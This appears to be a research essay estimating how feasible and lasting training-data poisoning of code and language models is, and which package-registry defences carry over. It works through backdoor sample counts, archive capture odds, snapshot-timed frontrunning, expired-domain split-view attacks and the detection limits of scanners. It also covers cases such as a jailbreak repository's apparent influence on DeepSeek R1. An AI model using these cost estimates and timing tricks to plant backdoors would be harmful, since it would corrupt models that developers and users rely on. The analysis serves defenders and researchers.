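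A Reddit group with similar aims had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post false stories for AI companies to collect. In June, DuckDuckGo's AI search results repeated one of them, that Donald Trump had died of rabies (Dellinger, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, 2026). DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models to summarize what its search finds, so the models probably read the story in the search results. Like the Pump.fun case, this is good evidence that attackers can influence what models retrieve, but little evidence that they can influence training.

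### Two puzzles about DeepSeek

The closest thing to a public claim of successful poisoning through GitHub concerns DeepSeek's R1 model. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that R1 dropped its safety rules when a user mentioned Pliny and asked it to "liberate" itself. Pliny had published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get models to ignore their rules, for more than 25 models in his GitHub repository. R1 had no internet connection during the test, so the paper infers that DeepSeek had trained it on the repository.

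R1 may well have been trained on the repository, but the test doesn't establish that the repository caused the behaviour. R1 could have learned about Pliny from social media posts, or it might have complied with the same request with any name in it. Trying the request with an invented name would have tested the second possibility. The article doesn't include any of DeepSeek's training data.

The other puzzle looks more like a backdoor in a code model. In an example from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, R1 wrote secure code for a programming task. When the request also mentioned a financial institution based in Tibet, the code had hard-coded secrets, handled user data insecurely, and wasn't valid PHP.

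A successful attack might look like this from the outside, but nothing in the example connects it to scraped code. It could be a side effect of how DeepSeek trained the model to handle political topics. The contrast may also be smaller than it appears in the example. LessWrong user gersonkroiz ran a follow-up test, and a commenter who looked at DeepSeek's answers to requests without any such words found that they were also "wildly insecure".

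### What the laboratories disclose

Laboratories could check their own training data for poison, but their public statements mostly don't cover such checks. Anthropic has described the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, but the researchers planted those documents themselves. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge, out of an open-weight model's training data, according to Fortune (2025). A filter for that purpose wouldn't catch code that is missing a password check.

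In the same article, the AI researcher Stella Biderman calls companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributes this to competition and worries about copyright. A company that found poisoned samples would have further reasons to keep quiet, because announcing it could alarm customers and show the attacker which samples to replace. A lack of announcements would therefore be weak evidence that the data is clean.

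Testing the finished models can't make up for this secrecy, because outsiders wouldn't know which trigger to try.

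## Estimating how feasible and how lasting poisoning is

No study has followed a poisoned code file from upload to a trained model, so the estimate below is a new calculation that combines figures from separate studies. Some of its assumptions could be wrong by a large factor.

### How much malware is online at one moment

The average number of malicious packages online, $L$, equals the rate at which they arrive, $\lambda$, times their mean lifetime, $W$:

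$$L = \lambda W.$$

This is Little's law, from queueing theory. If every package lasts exactly ten days, the packages online today are those that arrived in the past ten days. The law also holds when lifetimes vary, as long as the averages stay steady.

PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, or about 5.5 a day. If each report was about a different malicious package and every malicious package was reported, a mean lifetime of half a day would leave about three online at any time. A mean lifetime of 209 days, the average detection time in Ohm and colleagues' sample, would leave about 1,150.

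Neither lifetime is a measurement of PyPI today. Half a day is plausible only if people find malware about as fast as administrators remove it, and the 209 days come from an older sample, mostly from npm. The arrival rate is uncertain too. ReversingLabs detected 891 malicious PyPI packages in 2025, according to Security Boulevard. At that rate, about one malicious package would be online at any time if packages last half a day, and about 510 if they last 209 days. The choice of lifetime changes the estimate by a factor of about 400, so it matters much more than which count is used.

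### The chance that an archive visits in time

Suppose an archive visits a repository every $T$ days and an attacker who doesn't know the schedule publishes a file there. The next visit is equally likely to come at any time in the next $T$ days. Suppose also that the file is equally likely to disappear on any given day, however long it has been online. Its chance of lasting $s$ days is then $e^{-s/W}$, and averaging over the possible visiting times gives the capture probability:

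$$c = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^{-s/W}\,ds = \frac{W}{T}\left(1-e^{-T/W}\right).$$

Search engines have a similar problem, because their copies of web pages go out of date between visits. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, model how different revisiting policies affect how up to date the copies are. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) derives the same integral for the expected time between two visits.

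In experiments, 250 documents were enough to install a simple backdoor. Dividing 250 by $c$ gives the number of files an attacker would have to publish for the archive to capture 250 on average:

| Mean lifetime | Visit every 14 days | Visit every 90 days | Visit every 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 7,000 ($c$ = 3.6%) | 45,000 (0.56%) | 182,500 (0.14%) |
| 7 days | 580 (43%) | 3,200 (7.8%) | 13,000 (1.9%) |
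| 209 days | 260 (97%) | 310 (81%) | 530 (47%) |

Fast removal helps a lot when visits are rare. But once a file lasts longer than the gap between visits, the attacker gains little by keeping it up longer.

It isn't clear which column best describes Software Heritage, the archive behind The Stack v2. Software Heritage's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the average time between visits as a few days to a couple of weeks. However, the documentation on using its data describes a backlog of one to two years as of early 2025, which Software Heritage planned to reduce to days or weeks. Perhaps the archive keeps up with some code hosts but not others. The 90-day column is a compromise between the two figures.

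A backlog also differs from regular visits because a new repository has to survive the whole wait. With a mean lifetime of 209 days, a repository has a 17% chance of lasting one year and a 3% chance of lasting two.

An attacker can skip the queue by asking the archive to save a repository. Software Heritage says that requests for GitHub repositories need no approval and should take no more than a few hours. If a request takes three hours, even repositories that stay up for only half a day on average have a 78% chance of being captured. The attacker would then need to publish about 320 files instead of 45,000.

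### Why the average lifetime can mislead

Real lifetimes vary more than the formula implies. In Ohm and colleagues' sample, the mean was 209 days and the median was 67, whereas an exponential distribution with the same mean would have a median of 145. A log-normal distribution, which has a longer tail, can match both the mean and the median. With 90 days between visits, it gives a capture probability of about 64% and raises the number of files from 310 to 390.

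The few malicious items that stay up for a long time matter more when removal is usually fast. Suppose 99% of malicious items last half a day on average, and the other 1% go unnoticed and last 209 days on average. An archive that visits every 90 days would then have a 1.4% chance of capturing any given malicious item, more than twice the chance if there were no unnoticed items. About 60% of the malicious files it captured would come from the unnoticed 1%.

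These lifetimes come from package registries, but code corpora come mainly from GitHub. Bae and Yagemann's Go modules allow a rough check. About 31% of the malicious versions still had a repository online in August 2025, roughly four months after the campaign's two main waves. If repositories disappear at a steady rate, their mean lifetime is about 100 days. With visits every 90 days, the capture probability would be 66%, so about 380 files would be enough. GitHub therefore looks much closer to the slow case than to the fast one, at least for that campaign.

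### From captured files to training samples

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much deliberately bad code gets through public filters. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to AI crawlers, and ran the 1,003 code samples through a reproduction of the StarCoder2 pipeline. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of files taken straight from GitHub.

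Three people checked 164 of the code samples and found defects in 66.5% of them, including nonexistent functions, misused libraries and broken logic. One sample wrote an empty value when it had data to save and tried to save the data when there was none. Among the checked samples that passed the filters, 65.2% were defective, so filtering hardly changed the defect rate.

The filters did no better against TrojanPuzzle, a published attack on code-completion models. Its poisoned examples passed at most 3.3 percentage points less often than the clean originals.

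Nobody had put the Poison Fountain samples on GitHub, so the 93.6% applies to files that an attacker has already published there. Publishing them may not be hard, since Zhang and colleagues mention a tool called Slopinator that wraps poisoned code in repositories and uploads them automatically. The test also didn't measure commercial developers' private filters.

Deduplication could remove far more. Ladisa and colleagues' JavaScript malware shrank to about one distinct sample for every 20 uploads. Poison Fountain, which generates a new response for each request, would lose much less: 98% of the responses were unique. Adding these steps to the 90-day case gives:

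| Assumptions | Files to publish, half-day lifetime | Files to publish, 209-day lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The archive must capture 250 | 45,000 | 310 |
| 93.6% of captured files pass the filters | 48,000 | 330 |
| Deduplication then keeps only 1 in 20 | 960,000 | 6,600 |

Publishing 45,000 items is feasible. The script behind the late-2025 flood of npm packages would have published that many in less than four days, but its packages were near-copies of the kind that deduplication removes.

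An attacker can also put many files in one repository. If each repository contains 300 sufficiently different files, and about 280 of them pass the filters, one captured repository is enough. For a 95% chance that at least one is captured, the attacker needs two repositories that last 209 days, or about 540 that last half a day. The PolinRider attackers infected that many repositories in about three days.

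This calculation treats each repository's removal as independent. If one discovery leads GitHub to delete the whole batch, publishing more repositories helps less.

### Evidence from the web

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates most of the chain for web pages. It multiplies three figures to get a 0.13% chance of inclusion. About 3.4% of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the later filters kept 5.5% of those.

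The first figure assumes that the attacker tries pages at random. If the attacker posts only on pages with comments, each comment has about a 4% chance of entering the corpus, so the attacker needs to post about 6,300 comments instead of 190,000 to get 250 in. Some of those would be hard to post, since fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments allowed people to comment without an account.

These web filters were much stricter than the code filters, but they weren't singling out the poison. They passed 5.5% of the poisoned pages and only slightly more, 7.2%, of pages with their original comments. Poison placed in advertisements on other people's pages would probably not reach the training data. The researchers found no text ads in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because its crawler doesn't run the scripts that load them.

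Zhang and colleagues examined eight public addresses that served generated content meant to waste crawlers' time or poison training data. Common Crawl, a released corpus, stored 564 distinct documents of such content from three of them in the first half of 2026. The other five contributed nothing, for reasons such as blocking AI crawlers or loading the text with a script. The capture formula does not account for the chance that a crawler collects nothing, so it overestimates the success of an attacker whose pages or repositories the crawler never visits.

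One of the three addresses ran Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Two of Common Crawl's 2025 crawls captured 36 pages from the maze. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb, a public training dataset, that came from those crawls and found one of the 36 pages, or 2.8%. That is close to the 3.0% that the reproduced filters had let through.

A single page of nonsense about baseball and Las Vegas is far from a backdoor, but it got through publication, collection and filtering even though its operator hadn't designed it to.

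### Attacks timed to the snapshot

Fast removal protects a corpus only if the attacker can't predict when it will be copied. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how to predict this for Wikipedia. In their attack, which they call frontrunning, the attacker makes a malicious edit just before a snapshot. The snapshot keeps the edit even if an editor reverts it minutes later.

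English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers, which took nearly a day. They worked at about the same speed each time, so an attacker could estimate when a program would reach article $i$ from the previous snapshot:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}),$$

where $t_0$ is the snapshot's starting time, which Wikimedia published live. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the best reconstruction of the true time.

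Carlini and colleagues compared these predictions with 18 months of past edits and reversions, without editing any articles themselves. They conservatively estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into the snapshot. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so by the capture formula a randomly timed edit would have had only about a 0.7% chance of getting in. Rate limits and bans would stop an attacker from editing 6.5% of the encyclopedia, but 250 documents would be a tiny fraction of it.

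The same timing would make PyPI's fast removals almost irrelevant. If files last half a day on average, one published an hour before the copy is made has a 92% chance of still being there. The attacker would then need about 270 files instead of 45,000. Knowing only the week of the copying would still reduce the number to 3,500.

Builders of code corpora don't usually announce their crawls that precisely, so on-demand requests to Software Heritage are the closest equivalent for code.

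Carlini and colleagues' other attack, split-view poisoning, works after the builder has finished the dataset. Some image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the images separately. When a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images to later users. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries.

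Researchers bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads of the datasets they could have poisoned. In a separate local test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of a dataset, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

This attack gets easier as a dataset ages. Expired domains hosted 0.29% of the images in a dataset from 2022 and 6.48% of those in one from 2010.

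Source files from Software Heritage are much less exposed, because the archive stores each file under a hash of its contents. Tool-use data is a better target, because a server's owner can change the server after a builder tests it but before the builder records the data.

### Where the comparison with registry malware breaks down

The lifetimes behind these estimates come only from malware that somebody found. Poison that never runs triggers fewer alerts, so it could easily stay online for years. The half-day figure is therefore a bad guide to how long a careful poisoner's files would last, but the slow case hardly changes. Even if nobody ever removed a file, its capture probability couldn't exceed 100%, so with visits every 90 days the attacker would need only about 60 fewer files than the estimated 310.

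The number of malicious packages is a worse guide to the number of poisoning attempts, because most attackers publish these packages to steal. Theft is profitable immediately, and PyPI (2026) describes attackers who use stolen credentials to spread more malware for as long as that keeps working.

A poisoner waits much longer than a package attacker to find out whether the attack worked, and gets less information. An attacker who had planted files before the crawl for The Stack v3 could search that public corpus for them, but couldn't search a private one. Even after a model came out, the attacker couldn't tell from a failed trigger whether the files had been filtered out or the model had seen them and learned nothing.

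Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack against two image datasets and found none, although the attack had been possible and cheap for years. This is some evidence that few people have wanted to poison training data, but weaker evidence that few will want to in the future, because more people now rely on the models and the people who run Poison Fountain don't need to make money from it.

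### The case for worry and the case for doubt

These numbers can support a strong case for worrying about poisoning. A patient attacker could use a language model to help write 330 short, readable programs, no two of them near-copies. Because the programs contain no malware, they would likely stay on GitHub for months. Most would get into the archive and through the filters, and Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents worked on models of every size they tested. The attack would cost very little, and if it failed, the attacker could try again before the next snapshot.

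A sceptic would reply that the 250 documents only taught a model to produce gibberish, whereas Hu and colleagues needed roughly 500,000 to get their best results with a harmful command. The sceptic can add that real attackers reuse their files, that registries remove reported malware within hours, and that nobody has publicly traced a backdoor in a production model to scraped code.

Three inputs account for most of the disagreement:

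| Input | Worried reading | Sceptical reading | Effect on the number of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples the model needs | 250 | 500,000 | 2,000 times |
| Mean lifetime | 209 days | Half a day | About 145 times |
| Share left after deduplication | All | 1 in 20 | 20 times |

The attacker would need to publish 330 files under assumptions that make poisoning easy, and about 1.9 billion under assumptions that make it hard. The higher figure is nearly three times the number of files BigCode scanned for malware in The Stack v2.

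The sceptic's estimate of how long poisoned files last is the hardest of these inputs to defend, because it depends on people quickly noticing files that do nothing suspicious. The deduplication figure is also doubtful if the attacker can generate varied code. The sceptic's best argument is the number of samples needed. If poisoning a model takes 500,000 samples, an attacker would have to publish about 660,000 files, even with the worried reading's values for the other inputs. Larger corpora might require more if the poisoned share matters as well as the count.

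Even 660,000 files would fit in about 2,200 repositories with 300 files each, fewer than a third of the number that Apiiro counted for PolinRider, so collection probably isn't what prevents this kind of attack. The better reasons for doubt are that it may take a great deal of poison to teach a model a subtle harmful behaviour, and that few attackers have a reason to try. A campaign of that size would also be much harder to hide for months than a smaller one, and writing so many useful variations of the same lesson would take a lot of work.

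An experiment could narrow the range considerably by replacing the most uncertain number in the estimate with a measured one. Researchers could pretrain models on a public code corpus containing 250, 2,500 or 25,000 planted files that omit a security check after a trigger, then measure how often each model omits the check.

### How long poison lasts in each layer

People have to clean the source, the archive, the corpus and the model separately, and each copy can outlast the one before it.

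Conspicuous malware usually remains at its source for hours to months. An inconspicuous poisoned sample may remain indefinitely, since more than half of the files in The Stack v2 had never changed anywhere.

Archives keep files much longer. Software Heritage's *Content policy* states that the archive doesn't screen the code it collects. Other institutions also mirror the archive. Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors* explains that staff have to email the mirrors' operators about each removal, because the software for passing removals on isn't ready.

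Common Crawl's archive may be harder still to clean. Common Crawl says it responds to publishers' removal requests but stores its pages in an immutable format. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, a journalist at The Atlantic found no content file in the archive that appeared to have changed since 2016. If publishers with lawyers can't easily get their own articles removed, a researcher who reports a few hundred poisoned pages may not do better.

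Archives can also help investigators, because comparing copies of a repository saved at different times shows where someone has rewritten its history. The PolinRider attackers hid their changes by rewriting history. Software Heritage (2026) describes a study of 111 million repositories that it had archived at least twice in different states.

A poisoned sample in a corpus lasts as long as people use that version of the corpus, which can be years. Deleting known files by their hashes won't work for a service like Poison Fountain, whose output keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues had to identify its pages from crawl records instead.

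Some model developers now use a model to rewrite web text before training, which removes certain kinds of poison. In tests described in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, GPT-4o-mini rewrote pages paragraph by paragraph. Planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger string in 6.7%, but a false claim in plain English survived in 65.3%. The researchers didn't test code. A rewriting model might well remove a trigger, such as an odd comment about tide tables, but leave a flaw, such as a missing password check. A model trained on the result would then learn the flaw without the trigger.

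How long poisoning persists in the model depends on the behaviour it teaches and on later training. The same paper describes pretraining small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations reduced the difference to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias. This is encouraging, but the bias had no trigger, and Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived later training intact.

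Developers eventually replace a poisoned model, but if they train its successor on the same corpus, the new model learns from the same poisoned file, even if that file disappeared from GitHub years earlier.

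## Which registry defences work for training data

Dataset builders often have months between collecting a file and training on it, while registries have only hours to stop a malicious package before people install it. Dataset builders can also discard a file without breaking anyone's software. But registry defences mostly depend on somebody noticing the malware, and very few people are looking for poisoned samples.

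### Quarantine

Quarantine hides a project from installers and is easy to reverse, so PyPI can use it before anyone has confirmed that the project is malicious. When PyPI planned to automate quarantine, one option it considered was to require two reports, at least one of them from a trusted researcher, so that fake accounts alone couldn't take down a rival's package.

PyPI administrators reversed almost none of the first quarantines. Ordinary users supply many of the reports. Fiedler counted 498 reports through the public web form and 403 through the interface for trusted reporters.

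A dataset builder could copy quarantine by adding a reversible label that keeps a suspect file out of training until someone reviews it. A wrong label would do little harm because it could be removed. For text from PyPI, the builder could also use the registry's own decisions, since PyPI now publishes each project's status (active, archived or quarantined) in machine-readable form. Administrators later remove nearly all quarantined projects, so a builder should treat a missing project as a warning too.

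The reports that a quarantine system relies on are harder to reproduce for training data. Security companies compete to find malware on PyPI, but no comparable group searches code corpora for planted security holes, so a quarantine system for those corpora would stay mostly empty.

### Cooldowns

A cooldown makes an installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days, which gives other people time to find malware in it. William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten supply-chain attacks. In eight of them, the attackers had less than a week to do damage, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). A seven-day cooldown would have blocked those eight. All ten attacks had been discovered, though, so a week's wait would probably stop a smaller share of attacks overall.

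Few projects used cooldowns at first. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of 1,462 adopted its cooldown, most often with a delay of seven days. Another repository tried to, but its owners wrote `default` instead of `default-days` in the settings, so Dependabot didn't wait. GitHub made a cooldown the default in July 2026 (Willison, 2026). These findings don't measure how many attacks cooldowns have prevented.

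Critics have raised two main objections to cooldowns. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) points out that people who wait for new releases also wait for bug fixes and security patches. PyPI recommends pairing cooldowns with a vulnerability scanner for this reason, and Dependabot exempts security updates by default. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to discover the malware.

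Waiting costs a dataset builder much less, because a code corpus is usually months old by the time anyone trains on it. But waiting alone achieves nothing, since the builder already has a copy of the file. The builder also has to return to the source before training and drop whatever has disappeared. If malicious items disappear at a steady rate and last $W$ days on average, the share still online after the builder has held the data for $H$ days is

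$$e^{-H/W}.$$

| Mean lifetime at the source | Still online after 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | Under 0.001% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 7 days | 37% | 1.4% | Under 0.001% |
| 209 days | 97% | 87% | 65% |

Holding data for a month would therefore remove nearly all conspicuous malware. It would do little against inconspicuous poison, because a builder who waits relies on other people to find the bad files, and hardly anybody is looking for files that teach models bad habits.

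A cooldown would also help against attackers who time their edits to a snapshot. When editors on English Wikipedia revert vandalism, they do so within five minutes about half the time and within a day 90% of the time. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it.

Some builders already wait long enough before releasing a dataset. Months passed between the end of the crawl for The Stack v3 and its release, so its builders could have checked every repository again and excluded those that GitHub had since deleted, losing a little good code. If a repository is still online but has changed, the builder can take the new version, which may include a fix.

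### Hashes and lock files

A lock file lists the exact version of every package a program uses, with a hash of each downloaded archive. If an archive's hash later differs, the installer refuses it. This protection depends on the hashes, and PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze`, which many developers use as a lock file, records only names and versions.

Lock files work as well for datasets as for packages. A dataset's builder can publish a hash for every file or image, and anyone who downloads the data later can discard whatever doesn't match. This stops the attack in which someone buys an expired domain and serves different images from it. Several large image datasets now include such hashes.

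Hash checks also reject files that have changed harmlessly. In one image dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The rest had usually changed for ordinary reasons such as resizing. Builders of source-code datasets can avoid this problem by distributing the files instead of a list of URLs.

Registries also restrict changes to old releases. According to *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*, nobody can add a file to a PyPI release more than two weeks old, so an attacker with a stolen token can't put malware in a version that people have trusted for years. A dataset host could similarly refuse changes to a published version and require a new version number for each correction.

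A hash only proves that a file hasn't changed. If the file was already poisoned when the builder collected it, the hash will still match, and developers who stay on the old version will keep training on poisoned data.

### Account security and attestations

Since the beginning of 2024, PyPI has required everyone who publishes packages to use two-factor authentication. Fiedler writes that this has "drastically reduced" the risk of malware arriving through account takeovers, but his review gives no count of takeovers before and after the requirement.

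Publishing tokens remain a weak point because a thief can use a stolen one months later. With trusted publishing, the maintainer tells PyPI which build service may publish a project, and the service gets a token that expires quickly. PyPI can then attach an attestation, a signed statement of where and how the file was built. If a release of a well-known package suddenly lacks one, users have reason to be suspicious. More than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. The maintainers of litellm and telnyx adopted it only after the attacks on their projects.

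These measures establish who published a file but not whether that person means harm. Tanaka and colleagues recount how the attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust. Legitimate maintainers have also published destructive updates to their own packages in protest. A poisoner who opens a new account and publishes original files could have valid attestations for all of them.

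For training data, attestations are most useful after collection. A dataset's builder can sign each release, so that someone who alters the dataset with a stolen Hugging Face token can't pass off the result as the original. The builder can also record the source and date of every file, which makes later investigations easier.

Attestations are much less useful for a trained model. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that anyone can rebuild some software from its source and check that the result is identical, but two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. An attacker who controls a training cluster could therefore produce a poisoned model with a valid attestation, and a second run wouldn't expose it. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest rerunning the repeatable steps, such as preprocessing, to verify them, so that only the training itself would depend on trust.

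### Advisory feeds

Registries and security companies publish advisories about known malware. In principle, a dataset builder could use file hashes to find every listed package's files in the corpus and delete them.

The feeds have gaps, however. *PackageIntel* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gathered reports of 20,692 malicious npm and PyPI packages from 21 sources. Many security tools rely on the Snyk and OSV databases, but Snyk lacked 2,100 of these packages and OSV lacked 3,265. Advisories can also be late. Snyk added a PyPI package called colorwed about a month after a researcher reported it on Twitter. A delay like that matters to people installing packages, but much less to a builder who trains a model six months later.

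Advisories and research datasets also contain mistakes. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected npm packages from both to test malware detectors. Experts reviewed 7,787 of them and rejected 1,367 (18%) because they couldn't confirm any malicious action.

Published hashes may also fail to match the malicious files in a corpus. Strobes' *MAL-2026-593* (2026), an advisory for a malicious PyPI package, gives one SHA-256 hash without specifying what it covers. If it covers the whole archive, it won't match any individual source file. Even the hash of a single file won't match if the corpus uses Git's hashes, because Git adds a short header before hashing. The builder therefore needs the package itself, which the registry has usually deleted. The mirrors that make takedowns incomplete can sometimes supply it. In the npm test, researchers recovered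 4,547 deleted versions from them.

The builder must then pick out the malicious files. Attackers often copy a legitimate package and change a few lines, so blocking every file in a malicious package would also remove the genuine project's files.

Advisory matching is still worth doing because it takes little effort and finds known malware that a general antivirus scan, like the one run on The Stack v2, can miss.

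### Automated scanning

Scanners can flag packages before anyone reports them, but false alarms limit their use. PyPI started a scanning pilot in 2020 and ended it two years later because it flagged more harmless packages than administrators could handle.

Newer detectors do better. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on 91,949 releases uploaded to PyPI over 37 days. The detector counts features such as suspicious function calls and encoded strings, and its operator chooses how many false alarms to accept.

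| False-alarm setting | Malicious releases found, out of 216 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 |

At the 0.1% setting, the detector found 2.48 malicious releases and raised about two false alarms a day. Reviewing those false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week, less than the 20 minutes PyPI's maintainers had said they could spare. But it missed 124 of the 216 malicious releases, and it would have missed a larger share if the 216 had included malware that nobody has found yet.

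The same setting would be unworkable for a code corpus. The scan for The Stack v2 covered 654 million files, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 654,000 false alarms. At a minute each, checking them would take one person more than five years of full-time work.

Very few of the alarms would be real. If $\pi$ is the share of files that are malicious, $r$ the share of those that the detector finds, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

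$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

On PyPI this was 53%. If 250 of the 654 million files were malicious and the detector found them at the same rate, about 1 alarm in 6,100 would be correct. (This is only a rough comparison, since the detector judges whole packages rather than single files.)

However, a dataset builder could discard all flagged code without reviewing it, which PyPI can't do because it would delete legitimate packages. Losing 0.1% of a corpus would make little difference, and even the 10% setting, which found 91% of the known malware, might be tolerable for a large corpus. Most of the legitimate code lost would be code that handles networks, files and system commands, so a model trained on the rest might be worse at those tasks.

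Detectors also become less effective as malware changes. The 2026 npm comparison tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 popular, harmless packages:

| Detector | How it works | Correct alarms | Malware found | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model compares code with reports of known malware | 98.2% | 93.8% | Above 91% from 2021 onward |
| GuardDog | Rules trace data from sensitive sources to the network | 97.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% on the newest malware, after an earlier dip |
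| SAP (decision tree) | Learned statistical features | 99.9% | 65.6% | 87% for 2021 malware, 39% for 2023 |
| Cerebro | Learned patterns of behaviour | 99.2% | 58.8% | 77% for 2022, 27% for 2024–25 |
| Packj (static) | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 50.4% | 98.7% | Above 97% throughout |

Guo and colleagues found that SAP's performance dropped because malware had become simpler. The average package made 12.5 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 but only 6.8 in 2023, so it looked more like ordinary code. This suggests that poisoned samples will be hard to find, since they don't need to make any such calls.

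GuardDog's result is probably too favourable, because the experts who decided which packages were malicious used GuardDog and another of the tested tools to find the code to examine. In Montaruli and colleagues' test on a PyPI benchmark, GuardDog found less than 7% of the malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. The two tests used different registries and settings, but the gap is large enough that a builder should test a scanner on the corpus itself before relying on it.

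Computing time isn't the obstacle, because at GuardDog's speed in the npm comparison, a hundred ordinary computers could scan 654 million files in about four days.

### Detecting poison that isn't malware

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* tests the harder case, in which the poisoned code has no trigger and does nothing malicious. Each training sample paired a task description with Python code that performed the task. The attack left the description unchanged but replaced secure code with an insecure version that still worked. It poisoned up to 20% of the 1,200 training samples.

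Two of the detection methods, which examine a model already trained on the data, did badly. Spectral signature analysis searches for samples whose internal representations stand out, and activation clustering sorts the samples into two groups, one of which is meant to contain the poison. With 5% of the data poisoned, spectral signature analysis at its best found 28% of the poisoned samples, and only 14% of the samples it flagged were poisoned. Clustering sometimes flagged more than half of a clean dataset.

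Semgrep, which searches code for known insecure patterns, did better. At 5% poisoning it found 35 of the 60 poisoned samples but also flagged 80 clean ones. At the same false-alarm rate, it would flag about 46 million files in The Stack v2.

Some of Semgrep's success may have come from flagging risky tasks rather than insecure code. It flagged 91 samples in the clean dataset. After the attack replaced 240 of the secure programs with insecure versions, it flagged only 38 of the remaining clean samples. The other 53 flags had apparently been on the 240 programs that were replaced, which means Semgrep flagged about 22% of the secure versions, compared with 62% of the insecure ones. A builder who discarded everything it flagged would lose some of the best examples of how to do these tasks safely.

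The models were small and the dataset tiny, so the exact rates may not apply to a large corpus. An attacker could also make detection harder by splitting a payload across several samples so that none of them looks suspicious alone, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) explains.

An advantage of Semgrep is that a builder doesn't need to know whether a security hole was planted. Removing or repairing insecure code is useful either way, and accidental holes are far more common than planted ones.

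### After the model is released

Registries get a lot of help from victims in finding malware. When malware steals a password or crashes a computer, somebody investigates and may report it, as litellm's users did. If poisoned training data makes a coding assistant leave out a password check, the programmer using it will probably think the assistant made an ordinary mistake. Even if the programmer reports the mistake, the model's developer can't easily trace it to a training file.

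Registries can also tell people which versions to remove, but no equivalent record connects a dataset to the models trained on it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. The Observatory recommended that people stop distributing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could do this systematically because no software recorded which models descended from LAION-5B. Even a company that replaces a model on its own servers can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

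A developer who discovers the poison has several options:

| Response | Cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the files from the dataset | Low | Reliable for exact copies, but doesn't change existing models |
| Retrain on the cleaned dataset | Very high | Strong, if the developer has found enough of the poison |
| Train further on clean data | Moderate | Mixed: some backdoors vanished and others survived almost intact |
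| Make the model unlearn the behaviour | Potentially low | No scalable method for code backdoors |
| Block suspicious output as the model writes | Extra computing for every answer | Needs a clean model for comparison, and can make the code worse |

The clean models in Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that retraining is the most dependable remedy, but it is expensive even for a fairly small model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so repeating StarCoder2-15B's training on 4.1 trillion tokens would take about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations. If a processor performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, retraining would cost roughly $500,000, and the largest models would cost far more.

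Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the model reached any poisoned files would usually preserve little of the training. If 250 poisoned files are scattered at random through the training data, the model will on average reach the first one after 0.4% of the run.

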